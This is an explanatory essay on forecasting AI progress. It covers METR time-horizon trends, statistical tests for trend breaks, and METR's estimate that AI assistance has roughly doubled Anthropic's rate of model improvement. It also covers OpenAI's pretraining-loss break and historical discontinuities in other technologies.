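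METR's data cannot rule out an S-curve. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four shapes to it, including one with a ceiling, and found that they fit equally well. With steady exponential growth, models would reach a one-month horizon around September 2028. With a quadratic trend they would reach it in November 2027, and with the ceiling they almost never reached it. METR rejects S-curves for this data because growth has shown no sign of slowing and, when only the left side of the curve is visible, small changes in the data can move the ceiling enormously.

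Later results are evidence against the plateau. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint. The longest time horizons were 91 minutes in April 2025 and 137 minutes in August, so a midpoint in June implies a ceiling of roughly three to five hours for the single curve. Eleven days after the date on the paper, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours.

The two-component model allows more growth. Reasoning would be at half its ceiling in June 2026 and base ability would be past half, so together they could add at most two more doublings. The last model in the paper's data had a horizon of 2.7 hours in November 2025. At METR's seven-month doubling time, the horizon would reach about six hours by July 2026, so the ceiling would be below 24 hours. In November 2026 the leading models were completing tasks that take a person about a working week, and Faisal reports that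 the exponential trend had not broken. METR had changed its tasks by then, so the comparison with the predicted ceiling is rougher, but Opus 4.6 had already passed six hours in February 2026.

There is less evidence from the predicted turning point. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5, a new Anthropic model, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and judged it roughly on trend, but the tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit. From May until the November update, METR considered measurements of horizons above 16 hours unreliable, so its published results could hardly have shown a plateau above that level. Naam's figures on real work inside OpenAI fit a slowdown better, although researchers' choice of tasks may explain them.

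Ge and colleagues also made their forecast of a plateau conditional on no further breakthrough on the scale of reasoning, and they presented the model as a plausible alternative, not a firm prediction. Someone could still defend the forecast by arguing that such a breakthrough came in 2026, but they would need evidence other than continued growth, since otherwise any growth could count as proof of a breakthrough. The milder forecast in *METR Time Horizons* is still unresolved. It put growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. The 3.6-month doubling time reported in November is still equivalent to tenfold growth a year.

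### How long a real break stays hidden

A new growth rate is almost indistinguishable from the old one at first. If the doubling time falls from seven months to 3.5, the horizon after two months is only 22% above the old trend line. METR notes that the error bars on its horizons have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, so the standard error of one measurement is about half a doubling.

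From this we can estimate how many models a forecaster needs. Let c be the extra doublings per month, σ the standard error of each measurement in doublings, and t the months from the break to each new release. The ratio of signal to noise is

c × √(sum of t²) / σ

The ratio has to reach 2.8 to have an 80% chance of passing the usual 5% significance test. The table assumes a seven-month doubling time before the break and a new leading model every two months after it.

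| New doubling time | Speedup | Models needed, σ = 0.5 | Models needed, σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 1.4 times | 8 (16 months) | 5 (10 months) |
| 3.5 months | 2 times | 4 (8 months) | 3 (6 months) |
| 2.3 months | 3 times | 3 (6 months) | 2 (4 months) |

These are best cases because they assume that the forecaster knows the old trend line and the date of the break exactly, and that measurements appear on release day. METR needs at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model and skips some models. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that the measure hardly separates GPT-4 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was released 15 months later and is plainly better. GPT-4's confidence interval ends at 9.7 minutes and Sonnet's begins at 9.5, so the two overlap slightly.

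The 2024 break took about as long to establish as the table suggests. In August 2025, eleven months after o1-preview, Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* calculated doubling times of 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and about 210 historically, but concluded only that progress was probably somewhat faster. Epoch's estimate of when the trend bent used data up to December 2025, twenty months after the bend it found. The same uncertainty returned in 2026. Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend line but well within its confidence interval.

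Calling a break too early can make a forecast much too high. Greenblatt had earlier seen fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 reached two hours and 17 minutes, so a forecast of eight hours would have been 3.5 times the actual figure.

Waiting for proof can lead to larger errors. If the doubling time falls from seven months to 3.5 and a forecaster keeps extending the old line for eight months, the horizon will by then be 2.2 times the forecast. The old line's prediction for a year after that will be too low by a factor of seven. Restarting the old rate from the newest model reduces that factor to 3.3, and is worth doing even when the evidence for a new rate is weak. Cotra's January forecast used roughly this method, and it still soon looked too low.

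A forecaster can avoid much of both problems by using the test to update the probability of a break rather than to decide whether one has occurred. Someone who gave a break a one-in-five chance before seeing the ECI data would start with odds of 1 to 4. Epoch's Bayes factor of 5.7 raises those odds to 1.4 to 1, or a probability of 59%, so the old rate should still get substantial weight in the forecast. Someone who began at even odds would reach 85%.

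## Finding the cause of a change and whether it will last

A breakpoint test can show that a trend has changed, but the next forecast depends on why it changed. Suppose an index that used to rise 10 points a year has just risen 20 in one year. If the extra 10 came from a one-time improvement, the index should rise about 20 points in total over the next two years. If AI has begun to speed up its own development and the yearly gain keeps doubling, the index could rise 120 points over the same period.

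### Five causes and the patterns they leave

| Cause | Pattern in the data | Next two years in the example |
|---|---|---|
| One-off gain | A jump, then the old slope from a higher level | 20 points |
| New platform | A steeper straight line, starting at each lab when that lab adopts the method | 40 points |
| Backlog released at once | A slow stretch, then a fast one that fades | 27 points |
| AI speeding up AI research | A slope that keeps rising, first at the labs with the best AI tools | 120 points |
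| Change in measurement | A break in one measure that others lack, or one that begins when the test changes | 20 points |

Two of these figures need extra assumptions. The backlog figure is based on the assumption that the two 10-point years were years of delay, so the right rate is the average of 10, 10 and 20. For the AI research figure, the assumption is that the yearly gain keeps doubling each year, to 40 and then 80.

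The cause of a change determines the reference class. After a one-off gain or a change in measurement, the forecaster should resume the old trend from the newest score. After a platform shift, the class should include only models built on the new platform. If the change came from a backlog, the forecaster should use the whole period, including the slow years. If AI is speeding up research, no past period has the right rate, and the forecaster needs a model of how the rate itself changes.

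Changes in measurement can be small enough to miss. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in the statistical model behind its time horizons. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of older models by less. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, so a year that seemed to contain three doublings might really have contained 2.7.

The causes can also occur together, or one after another, as they may have done at Anthropic.

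### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an investigation that METR conducted inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with a team equal to about two and a half full-time people. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, headcount, AI use and training compute (the computing power used to train models). METR estimates that Anthropic is now improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

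The public part of the case rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the ECI. Its scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analyzing the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speedup. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025.

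Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's own researchers did not all agree on the cause. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong thread, notes that one of them favoured an explanation other than AI, which Anthropic redacted. Of the eleven researchers METR quoted, one ranked hiring as the top cause and another ranked it in the top two.

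The scores of unreleased models, which METR's report added, don't fit a one-off gain with an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. Including them raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz grants that someone looking only at public models could see a single step at Claude Mythos Preview and no other change in the rate. A jump may still explain part of the change, since dprkay redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well.

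If the old rate was about 15 points a year, a jump with no change in slope implies 30 more points over two years. A slope 1.63 times the old one implies 49, and 1.9 times implies 57. The forecast therefore depends much more on whether the slope changed than on whether there was also a jump.

### How much of the speedup is AI's

Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and not their quality. In a METR research note, Kwa (2026) estimated what the gain would be if the new code were as good and as concise as the old. Under standard economic assumptions, a researcher's effective output more than doubled in every model Kwa tried. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

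Twice the research labour would not mean twice the progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

rate of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Under this formula, doubling labour alone multiplies the rate of progress by 2^0.55, or 1.46. Doubling the rate would take 3.5 times as much labour if R&D compute stayed fixed, or twice as much if compute also doubled.

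Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had good reason to let research labour and experiment compute grow together, since faster researchers have more experiments to run. If they did grow together, labour would account for 55% of their joint effect. If METR's 80% measures that joint effect, AI's own share of the acceleration is 0.55 × 80%, or 44%. Tadepalli also concludes that the share is below half. METR's finding about training compute does not settle the question, because a company can spend much more on experiments without making its final training runs grow any faster.

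A lab can copy AI workers cheaply, but chips for experiments are expensive and take time to obtain. The larger the chips' share of the speedup, the more it will depend on chip supply to continue over the next two years.

### One platform shift that may have arrived twice

nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that the pseudonymous writer began in 2024, responded to METR's report by splitting the ECI trend by company. The slope of the industry's best scores had roughly doubled in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models. According to nostalgebraist, that acceleration was really OpenAI's. OpenAI's models sped up and overtook the others, so for a while the industry's trend was OpenAI's trend. Anthropic's models show no speedup in 2024. Their slope roughly doubled in late 2025, and the data, though sparse and noisy, look fairly straight on both sides of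 the break.

Each company has sped up once, by about the same factor. If AI assistance had doubled the industry's pace on top of the earlier doubling, the best models would now be improving four times as fast as before 2024, and they are not. nostalgebraist therefore suggests that Anthropic's speedup may be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later.

This account could also explain why the speedup in METR's report fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the gap, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. If nostalgebraist is right, we would expect a smaller figure, because the lead passed from OpenAI's already steep line to Anthropic's slightly steeper one.

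The timing fits this explanation less well. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before the break. For the explanation to hold, Anthropic must have been late to scale up reinforcement learning, not to adopt it.

The timing also counts against the AI explanation, because a model released in late 2025 reflects research from months earlier, when AI agents were much weaker. METR largely concedes this by saying that other factors mattered more at that point. But if something else drove the speedup in late 2025 and AI drives most of it now, either the other factor's contribution shrank as AI's grew, or the slope has risen during 2026. dprkay suspects the slope rose, from about 1.5 times the old rate for much of the year to about 2 times now.

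Several kinds of data would help to separate the two explanations.

| Evidence | If reinforcement learning arrived late | If AI is speeding up research |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's slope in 2027 | Constant, then perhaps slower | Still rising |
| OpenAI's slope on the same index | Stays near its rate since 2024 | Rises a second time |
| Anthropic's reinforcement learning compute in 2025 | Grows unusually fast before the break | Grows at its usual pace |
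| Time to finish comparable research projects | Need not change | Falls before models improve |

Anthropic gave METR some of this evidence, in the form of internal data on reinforcement learning and on how the company divided its training compute, and METR still attributed most of the current speedup to AI. That judgement deserves some weight, though less than data outsiders could examine themselves. The public evidence is consistent with reinforcement learning having started the break in 2025 and AI assistance having helped to sustain it in 2026.

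We can't yet settle the question from the shape of the trend. A 30-point gain over Anthropic's last year could come from a constant slope of 30 points a year or from one that climbs steadily from 22.5 to 37.5. Halfway through the year, the two paths are only 1.9 points apart, while Epoch AI's 90% intervals for o1-mini and o1 are each three to five points wide. If both patterns continue for another year, the paths will end 15 points apart, and results from a handful of models should show which is right.

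### Reinforcement learning can catch up only once

If reinforcement learning caused the steeper slope, a forecaster still has to ask how long that slope can last. When developers began training reasoning models, they used a tiny share of their compute for reinforcement learning and nearly all of it for pretraining. Compute for reinforcement learning can grow much faster than total compute while its share is small, but not once its share is large.

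Suppose a lab's training compute grows fourfold each year, and reinforcement learning rises from 1% of it to 50% in two years. Reinforcement learning compute then grows by 16 × 50, or 800 times, which is about 28-fold a year. After that the share can at most double, so growth soon falls back to fourfold a year. If ability rises with the logarithm of this compute, yearly gains from reinforcement learning fall by more than half, even though the method works as well as before, because its compute doubles only 2 times a year instead of 4.8.

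Until the catch-up ends, a one-off gain spread over two years looks just like a new platform with a permanently steeper slope. *METR Time Horizons* bases its forecast of a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 on this argument.

dprkay's impression is that the share is now very high and perhaps impossible to double again. Yet time horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months in November 2026. Reinforcement learning might have further to go than dprkay thinks, better methods might be getting more out of each unit of compute, or another source of progress might have taken over. The argument is a good reason not to extrapolate the 2024–26 rate for many years, but it has been a poor guide to when the slowdown will come. It also suggests that companies will slow down at different times. If Anthropic scaled up a year after OpenAI, its fast progress should also end later.

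### Whether the gain compounds

If AI assistance is the cause, the speedup could compound, because better models speed up the research that produces the next ones. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if the acceleration does compound, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) within a year. Cotra did not work on METR's assessment or see the unredacted version.

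Cotra also compares METR's findings with a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic reaches the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and when AI's own research work, rather than extra compute or other inputs, plausibly explains the difference. Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but Cotra reads METR's report as showing that it already has. If Anthropic's rate before October 2025 was low because large-scale reinforcement learning had not yet arrived, doubling that rate is less impressive.

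A simple calculation (not Cotra's own model) shows how compounding can lead to such a short forecast. Suppose a lab takes 12 months to improve its models by some fixed amount, and the better models then double the speed of research. The next improvement of that size takes 6 months and doubles the speed again, and the ones after it take 3 months, 1.5 months and so on. All of them together take

6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months

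The result depends on each improvement being no harder than the last. If an improvement multiplies research speed by f and the next one is h times as hard, each step takes h/f times as long as the one before. In the table, f is always 2.

| How much harder each step is (h) | Length of the next step | Time for all later steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 1 year |
| 1.5 | 9 months | 3 years |
| 2 | 12 months | No limit, because progress stays steady |

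No real process will complete infinitely many steps, so the totals mean only that progress becomes extremely fast before that much time has passed. We can learn something about f from one observed doubling but very little about h, even though h determines whether the total is one year or progress stays steady.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits the feedback loop into three stages. More capable AI supplies more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces more capable AI. Davidson considers METR's report strong evidence for the first stage but updated less on the second. A twofold speedup without faster growth in compute rules out the view that compute already limits research severely, but a compute shortage could still appear later. Davidson is unsure whether the loop will lead to runaway progress, and is less confident than the AI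 Futures Project that it will.

Tadepalli's argument weakens part of this. If Anthropic sped up by giving its researchers more compute for experiments, the speedup does not show that labour can produce a speedup without extra compute.

Davidson also points out that anyone who doubts that AI assistance made researchers much more productive still has to explain the acceleration. Each unit of research effort must then have produced more progress than before, perhaps because reinforcement learning opened up easy gains. That would strengthen the stage from effort to capability, but easy gains can run out, so it supports continued acceleration less than a lasting rise in research productivity would.

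For a two-year forecast, the doubled rate is a sensible middle case. The range should also cover a return to the old rate in its lower part, in case the catch-up ends soon, and compounding in its upper part. The upper part should extend much further from the middle, because compounding would add far more progress than a return to the old rate would remove.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining loss of the company's models back to GPT-3.5. The loss is log-perplexity, the average of −ln p over the tokens (words or parts of words) in a text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. OpenAI measured it on a fixed set of code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training.

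In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a bent line to the losses of 13 of these models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Because the loss is measured in natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token grew by about 2% a year before the change and 17% a year after it. Other ways of fitting the trend give a ratio between four and ten, according to a Swedish news article, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

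The ratio is this large in good part because progress was slow in the years before the break, and dividing by a rate close to zero makes any recovery look large. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later.

Part of that flatness may come from the measurement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the graph may not correct for this. Suppose a file has 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.50, for a total of 500. A new tokenizer that splits the same file into 950 longer tokens would raise the average to 0.526, even if the model predicted the whole file just as well as before. That rise would hide more than a year of progress at the old rate. But a change made in 2024 cannot by itself produce a steep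 fall in 2026. Mowshowitz also mentions that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact, and that OpenAI admits its code sample is small. Mowshowitz doubts that either concern explains the break, but both are reasons to trust the direction of the break more than its exact size.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, explains the break as a backlog. OpenAI had struggled for about two years to scale up pretraining. Then, around March 2026, came a model that its developers called Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By then OpenAI also had far more computing power than its earlier training runs had used, so it could scale up several times in quick succession. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and the model behind GPT-6.2, long enough for another very large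 training run, which usually takes three or four. gw doesn't claim to know that this is what happened, but considers it the default explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out.

On this reading, the average rate over the delay and the release together is a better one to extend than either slope. About three and a quarter years at 0.022 a year and six to nine months at 0.156 average 0.04 or 0.05 a year. At that rate, the loss would fall by about 0.09 over the next two years, compared with 0.04 at the old slope and 0.31 at the new one.

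Anthropic's loss curve provides a rough control for OpenAI's. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on December 4, reports the loss of Anthropic's models. According to Techkoll, METR's reading is that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly. The change may be less clear because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. A backlog specific to OpenAI would produce this difference, but it can't explain Anthropic's apparent speedup, so a shared cause, such as better training methods or AI assistance, may also be at work. The two companies used different text, so their slopes are not directly comparable.

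AI assistance more plausibly explains the later part of the fall than its start, because the research behind a model from early 2026 was mostly done in 2025. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki thinks a burst of discoveries in training methods, with AI contributing, could come as soon as 2027. A forecaster who expects this burst should not treat the existing break as proof that it has begun.

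The next few models will help show whether OpenAI has been working through a backlog of delayed ideas. If it has, the curve should flatten once those ideas are in use. It had not flattened by November. In OpenAI's data, an internal model that METR left out of its fit has a lower loss than GPT-6.2. One more model on a steep line is some evidence against a backlog that has already run out, but little evidence for or against one that will last another year.

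### Why the capability indexes did not bend

If better prediction makes models more capable, a break in the loss trend should also appear in capability scores. METR found no corresponding break in 2026 in either the ECI or the METR Capability Index (MCI), which Kinniment and colleagues used in their November update.

Three METR researchers suggested a reason in a December 5 research note. Models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, the text they write while working on a problem. Using these tokens better can raise benchmark scores even if the base model hardly improves, and both indexes let models write at length. OpenAI's progress may have come mainly from better use of output tokens in some years and from better pretraining in others. The researchers present this as a hypothesis, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its full reports.

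Two breaks can cancel out. Suppose an index rises 15 points a year. In 2025, pretraining contributes 2 of those points and better use of output tokens contributes 13. In 2026, pretraining contributes 9 and better use of tokens contributes 6. The index's trend stays straight, although pretraining has become the larger source of progress.

There is good evidence that capability can rise while loss barely changes. Lorica gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. Kaplan reports that large-scale reinforcement learning also greatly increased capability at Anthropic, with almost no change in loss.

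Kaplan still considers loss an excellent research tool, for instance for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Kaplan has reservations about Pachocki's proposal that labs use loss to set common limits on development, because loss misses much of what makes models capable and a limit on it would encourage labs to get more out of reinforcement learning instead. The sevenfold break in loss therefore does not justify multiplying the growth rate of a capability index by seven.

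But the index can stay straight even if the main source of progress has changed. If pretraining has recently replaced reinforcement learning as that source, the index will stay on its line only while the pretraining gains last, and those gains may come from a backlog. If both sources deliver large gains at the same time, the index should bend upwards.

Someone could test METR's hypothesis by rerunning OpenAI's models on the same benchmarks with a strict limit on output tokens, so that skill in using long answers matters less. If the hypothesis is right, scores should start rising faster in early 2026, when the loss started falling faster. If scores stay on their earlier trend, the fall in loss on OpenAI's code probably has less to do with general ability than it appears to.

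## Collecting candidate classes from earlier AI and other technologies

The causes of the latest speedups at Anthropic and OpenAI are still disputed, so forecasters have reason to look at what happened to other trends when a new platform arrived. For each case, it helps to know the size of the jump, the change in slope afterwards and how much data supports both. Computing costs are one such class, and the history of AI provides several more. The trend in computing costs broke when the first electronic computers arrived, but continued through the switch to transistors.

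### Four earlier shifts in AI

AlexNet, the deep network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, is the usual example of a sudden advance. The winning programs mislabelled 28.2% of images in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, and AlexNet mislabelled 16.4%. The research group AI Impacts converts such jumps into years of progress at the earlier rate. The error had fallen by 2.4 points the year before, so AlexNet's drop of 9.4 points was 3.9 years of progress in one year, or about three years ahead of schedule. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* also gives a lead of four years using the logarithm of the error, and six using its reciprocal.

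Those estimates rest on a trend with only two points, and the following years are more informative. The winning error rate fell by 9% from 2010 to 2011, by 36% in 2012, when AlexNet won, and then by an average of 40% a year until 2015, when it reached 3.6%. AlexNet's win therefore looks like the start of a steeper trend, although one earlier interval is weak evidence for the old rate.

Go programs had a longer record. In October 2015 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which won 99.8% of its games against other programs, beat the European champion Fan Hui five games to none. Some experts had thought such a result was a decade away. But in 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend in Go programs' strength and predicted that they would overtake the best humans in about four years. He was off by only one year. Progress had slowed shortly before AlphaGo, so a forecaster who relied on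 the most recent part of the trend would probably have done worse.

Hardware accounts for part of AlphaGo's lead. Its largest version used 280 GPUs and 1,920 CPUs, far more than any earlier Go program had used. Extra hardware alone raised its rating from about 2,200, an amateur level, to well over 3,000, a professional level. Rival programs had also begun to use neural networks and were improving quickly. Nobody ran them on hardware comparable to AlphaGo's, so it is hard to say how much of the gap came from DeepMind's new method.

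Neural machine translation at first scored below the older phrase-based method, so a forecaster who judged it by that first score would have missed the shift. In 2014 the best phrase-based system, which assembled translations from short fragments, scored 37.0 on a standard English–French test. A neural system that Ilya Sutskever and colleagues built at Google scored 34.8. By 2016 Google's neural system had reached 41.2, and a year later the transformer roughly matched that with a small fraction of the computing power. Contest organisers changed the test texts every year, so there is no long series of scores to show how far ahead of trend these results were.

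The clearest jump came in protein structure prediction. Every two years, teams in a contest called CASP predict the shapes of proteins from their amino acid sequences. DeepMind's first AlphaFold won in 2018. The biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi wrote in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* that progress had been unusually large, and that if the new pace held, the field might be close to a solution in another two rounds, or four years. The field got there in one round, after DeepMind replaced the first system with an entirely different network. In 2020, the new system, AlphaFold 2, reached a median accuracy of 92.4 out of 100 and scored 244 in the assessors' ranking, against 91 for the next group. AlQuraishi later wrote in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* that the first AlphaFold was within the normal bounds of academic progress, though at a faster pace, and that the second was well outside them.

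Both AlphaFolds were neural networks, so a forecaster who treated them as one platform would have expected the 2020 results to resemble those from 2018. Of the four shifts, only AlphaFold 2 was clearly far ahead of a trend people had followed for years. AlphaGo was ahead of the recent trend but close to the long-term one.

### The compute behind the models

A platform shift can also change how much computing power developers use. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, estimated the computing power used to train 123 notable systems since 1952. Before 2010 it doubled every 21.3 months, roughly in line with Moore's law. From 2010, as deep learning spread, it doubled every 5.7 months. The change was almost entirely in slope, with no visible jump in the data, and dating it to 2012 instead hardly alters the result. Over twelve years, the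 old rate implies growth of about 110-fold and the new rate about 40 million-fold.

A second group of systems appeared in late 2015, starting with AlphaGo. Large companies trained them with 10 to 100 times as much compute as other systems of the time. Compute within this group doubled about every ten months, while compute for ordinary systems followed its earlier trend. Sevilla and colleagues sorted systems into the two groups partly by intuition, and they are not confident in the distinction.

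The sorting affects estimates of how fast training compute grows. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, found a doubling time of 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, using 15 systems. A later analysis by Alex Lyzhov found a doubling time of more than two years between 2018 and 2020. Sevilla and colleagues attribute the disagreement to small samples and to fitting a single trend across both groups. The first analysis included the companies' one-time jump to larger budgets and treated it as a growth rate, while the second covered only the period after the jump. A forecaster who extended the 3.4-month doubling time in 2018 would have made the error described earlier of projecting a one-time jump forward.

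Compute is an input, though, and a company can raise its spending without getting a proportionate gain in ability.

### A platform whose advantage grows

Better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with less compute. Researchers measure this with the compute-equivalent gain, which is 10 if a new algorithm needs a tenth of the compute to match an old one. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the gain for language-model algorithms between 2012 and 2023 was 22,000.

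In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of that factor by removing individual improvements from a small transformer and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The separate gains, including the one from switching to the transformer, multiply to 21.7, but the measured gain from all of them combined was only 7.9, because the improvements overlapped.

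They then trained transformers and LSTMs, the sequential networks that had led language modelling before 2017, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It was about 8-fold at a modest performance target and 29-fold at a harder one, and by extrapolation it was about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017. Extending the curves to 2023 budgets gives the following breakdown:

| Source of gain, 2012–2023 | Factor | Share of total, in logarithms |
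|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and training data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Improvements that do not depend on scale | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The shares use logarithms because the factors multiply. For the transformer, ln(352)/ln(3,360) = 5.86/8.12, or 72%.

Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the measured gain of recent transformers over LSTMs rises by 63% a year, even if nobody improves the transformer, because compute budgets grow about 4.1-fold a year. This means the advantage grows roughly as the 0.35 power of compute. A forecaster plotting efficiency against time would therefore see such a platform shift largely as a steeper slope, which would flatten if compute stopped growing. Measured against an ordinary transformer instead of an LSTM, the same recent models show a constant twofold gain.

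The 72% is extrapolated from models with at most 29 million parameters to training budgets of up to 1.3 × 10²² operations. Small errors in the LSTM's scaling curve become large when extrapolated that far, and more careful tuning might have narrowed the gap. This total also differs from the earlier estimate by an unexplained factor of 6.5. The work stops at 2023, before reasoning models, so its evidence on platform shifts comes from essentially one case. It is still good evidence that small experiments can understate how important a new platform will become.

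### Jumps measured in years

Forecasters can draw a broader class from technology in general. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to explosives. The researchers measured the size of each jump in years of progress, as they did for AlexNet.

| Largest jump in the trend | Trends, out of 38 | Share |
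|---|---|---|
| At least 10 years | 20 | 53% |
| At least 100 years | 15 | 39% |
| At least 100 years, and clearly outside the earlier trend | 12 | 32% |

Ten events produced all the jumps in the last row. They include nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph cables and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, which was about four times as fast as the best liner.

These shares are too high for technology as a whole, because the researchers were looking for discontinuities. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they began with around ninety suggested discontinuities. AI Impacts treats its figures as a loose upper bound. In the LessWrong post *a prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere judged that 12 of 50 technologies (24%) had shown a big discontinuity. If a third of those survived a stricter investigation, as Sempere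 supposes, the share would fall to 8%.

Measuring jumps in years of past progress causes a further problem for AI forecasters, because a ten-year jump is a far larger change in a fast trend than in a slow one. If a time horizon doubles every seven months, ten years of progress multiplies it by about 145,000. The fourfold jump that doubled the apparent growth rate in the earlier example is only 14 months of progress, far too small for AI Impacts to count. Even a three-year jump, like AlexNet's, would multiply a time horizon by 35. Neither of the two AI trends in the study, image recognition and chess, had a ten-year jump, but this is little evidence about the smaller jumps that would ruin an AI forecast. Chess ratings were very regular between 1984 and 2018, but AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* still records a four-year jump in 2008.

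How far a technology appears to break from a past trend also depends on the curve assumed for that trend. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic curve, which fits the earlier ships better.

The changes in growth rate that tended to accompany the jumps are more useful for AI forecasts. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, noticed that 15 of the 38 trends changed their growth rate sharply at least once, and that in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year until 1987, when a new ceramic material raised it by the equivalent of 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. The record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year. If the pattern is real, a forecaster who sees a jump should give more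 weight to faster progress afterwards. Grace calls it a quick observation that needs checking, and part of it could be an artefact, since the first point on a steeper line looks like a jump when the data points are widely spaced.

Some of the jumps were also foreseeable. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but they had no effect on the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when their range became long enough. By then they were far faster than ships. A forecaster who plotted the speed and range of aeroplanes as well as the record could have seen the sudden break approaching. Neural translation was in a similar position in 2014. Forecasters should therefore keep a separate trend for each serious rival to the current platform, even while the rival is behind.

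### Plateaus, steps and disk drives

In a common theory, each technology follows an S-curve, and a new platform starts below the old one, crosses it once and finishes above it. If this were reliable, forecasters could take a flattening trend as a sign that a platform was nearly exhausted.

Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis tested the theory in *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), using 14 technologies from four markets. They did not find single S-curves. Performance typically rose in irregular steps, staying flat for a long time and then improving sharply, sometimes more than once. The performance curves of rival technologies crossed more than once in some cases and never in others. The sample is small, and infrequent product releases can make steady research progress look like steps. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a flat year as the top of the curve, as forecasters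 might have done with OpenAI's pretraining loss before 2026.

The management scholar Clayton Christensen found a similar difficulty in disk drives. Some companies abandoned ferrite recording heads for thin-film ones early, believing ferrite was near its limit, while competitors kept improving ferrite heads for years. The limit each company's engineers perceived was a poor guide to the technology's actual limit.

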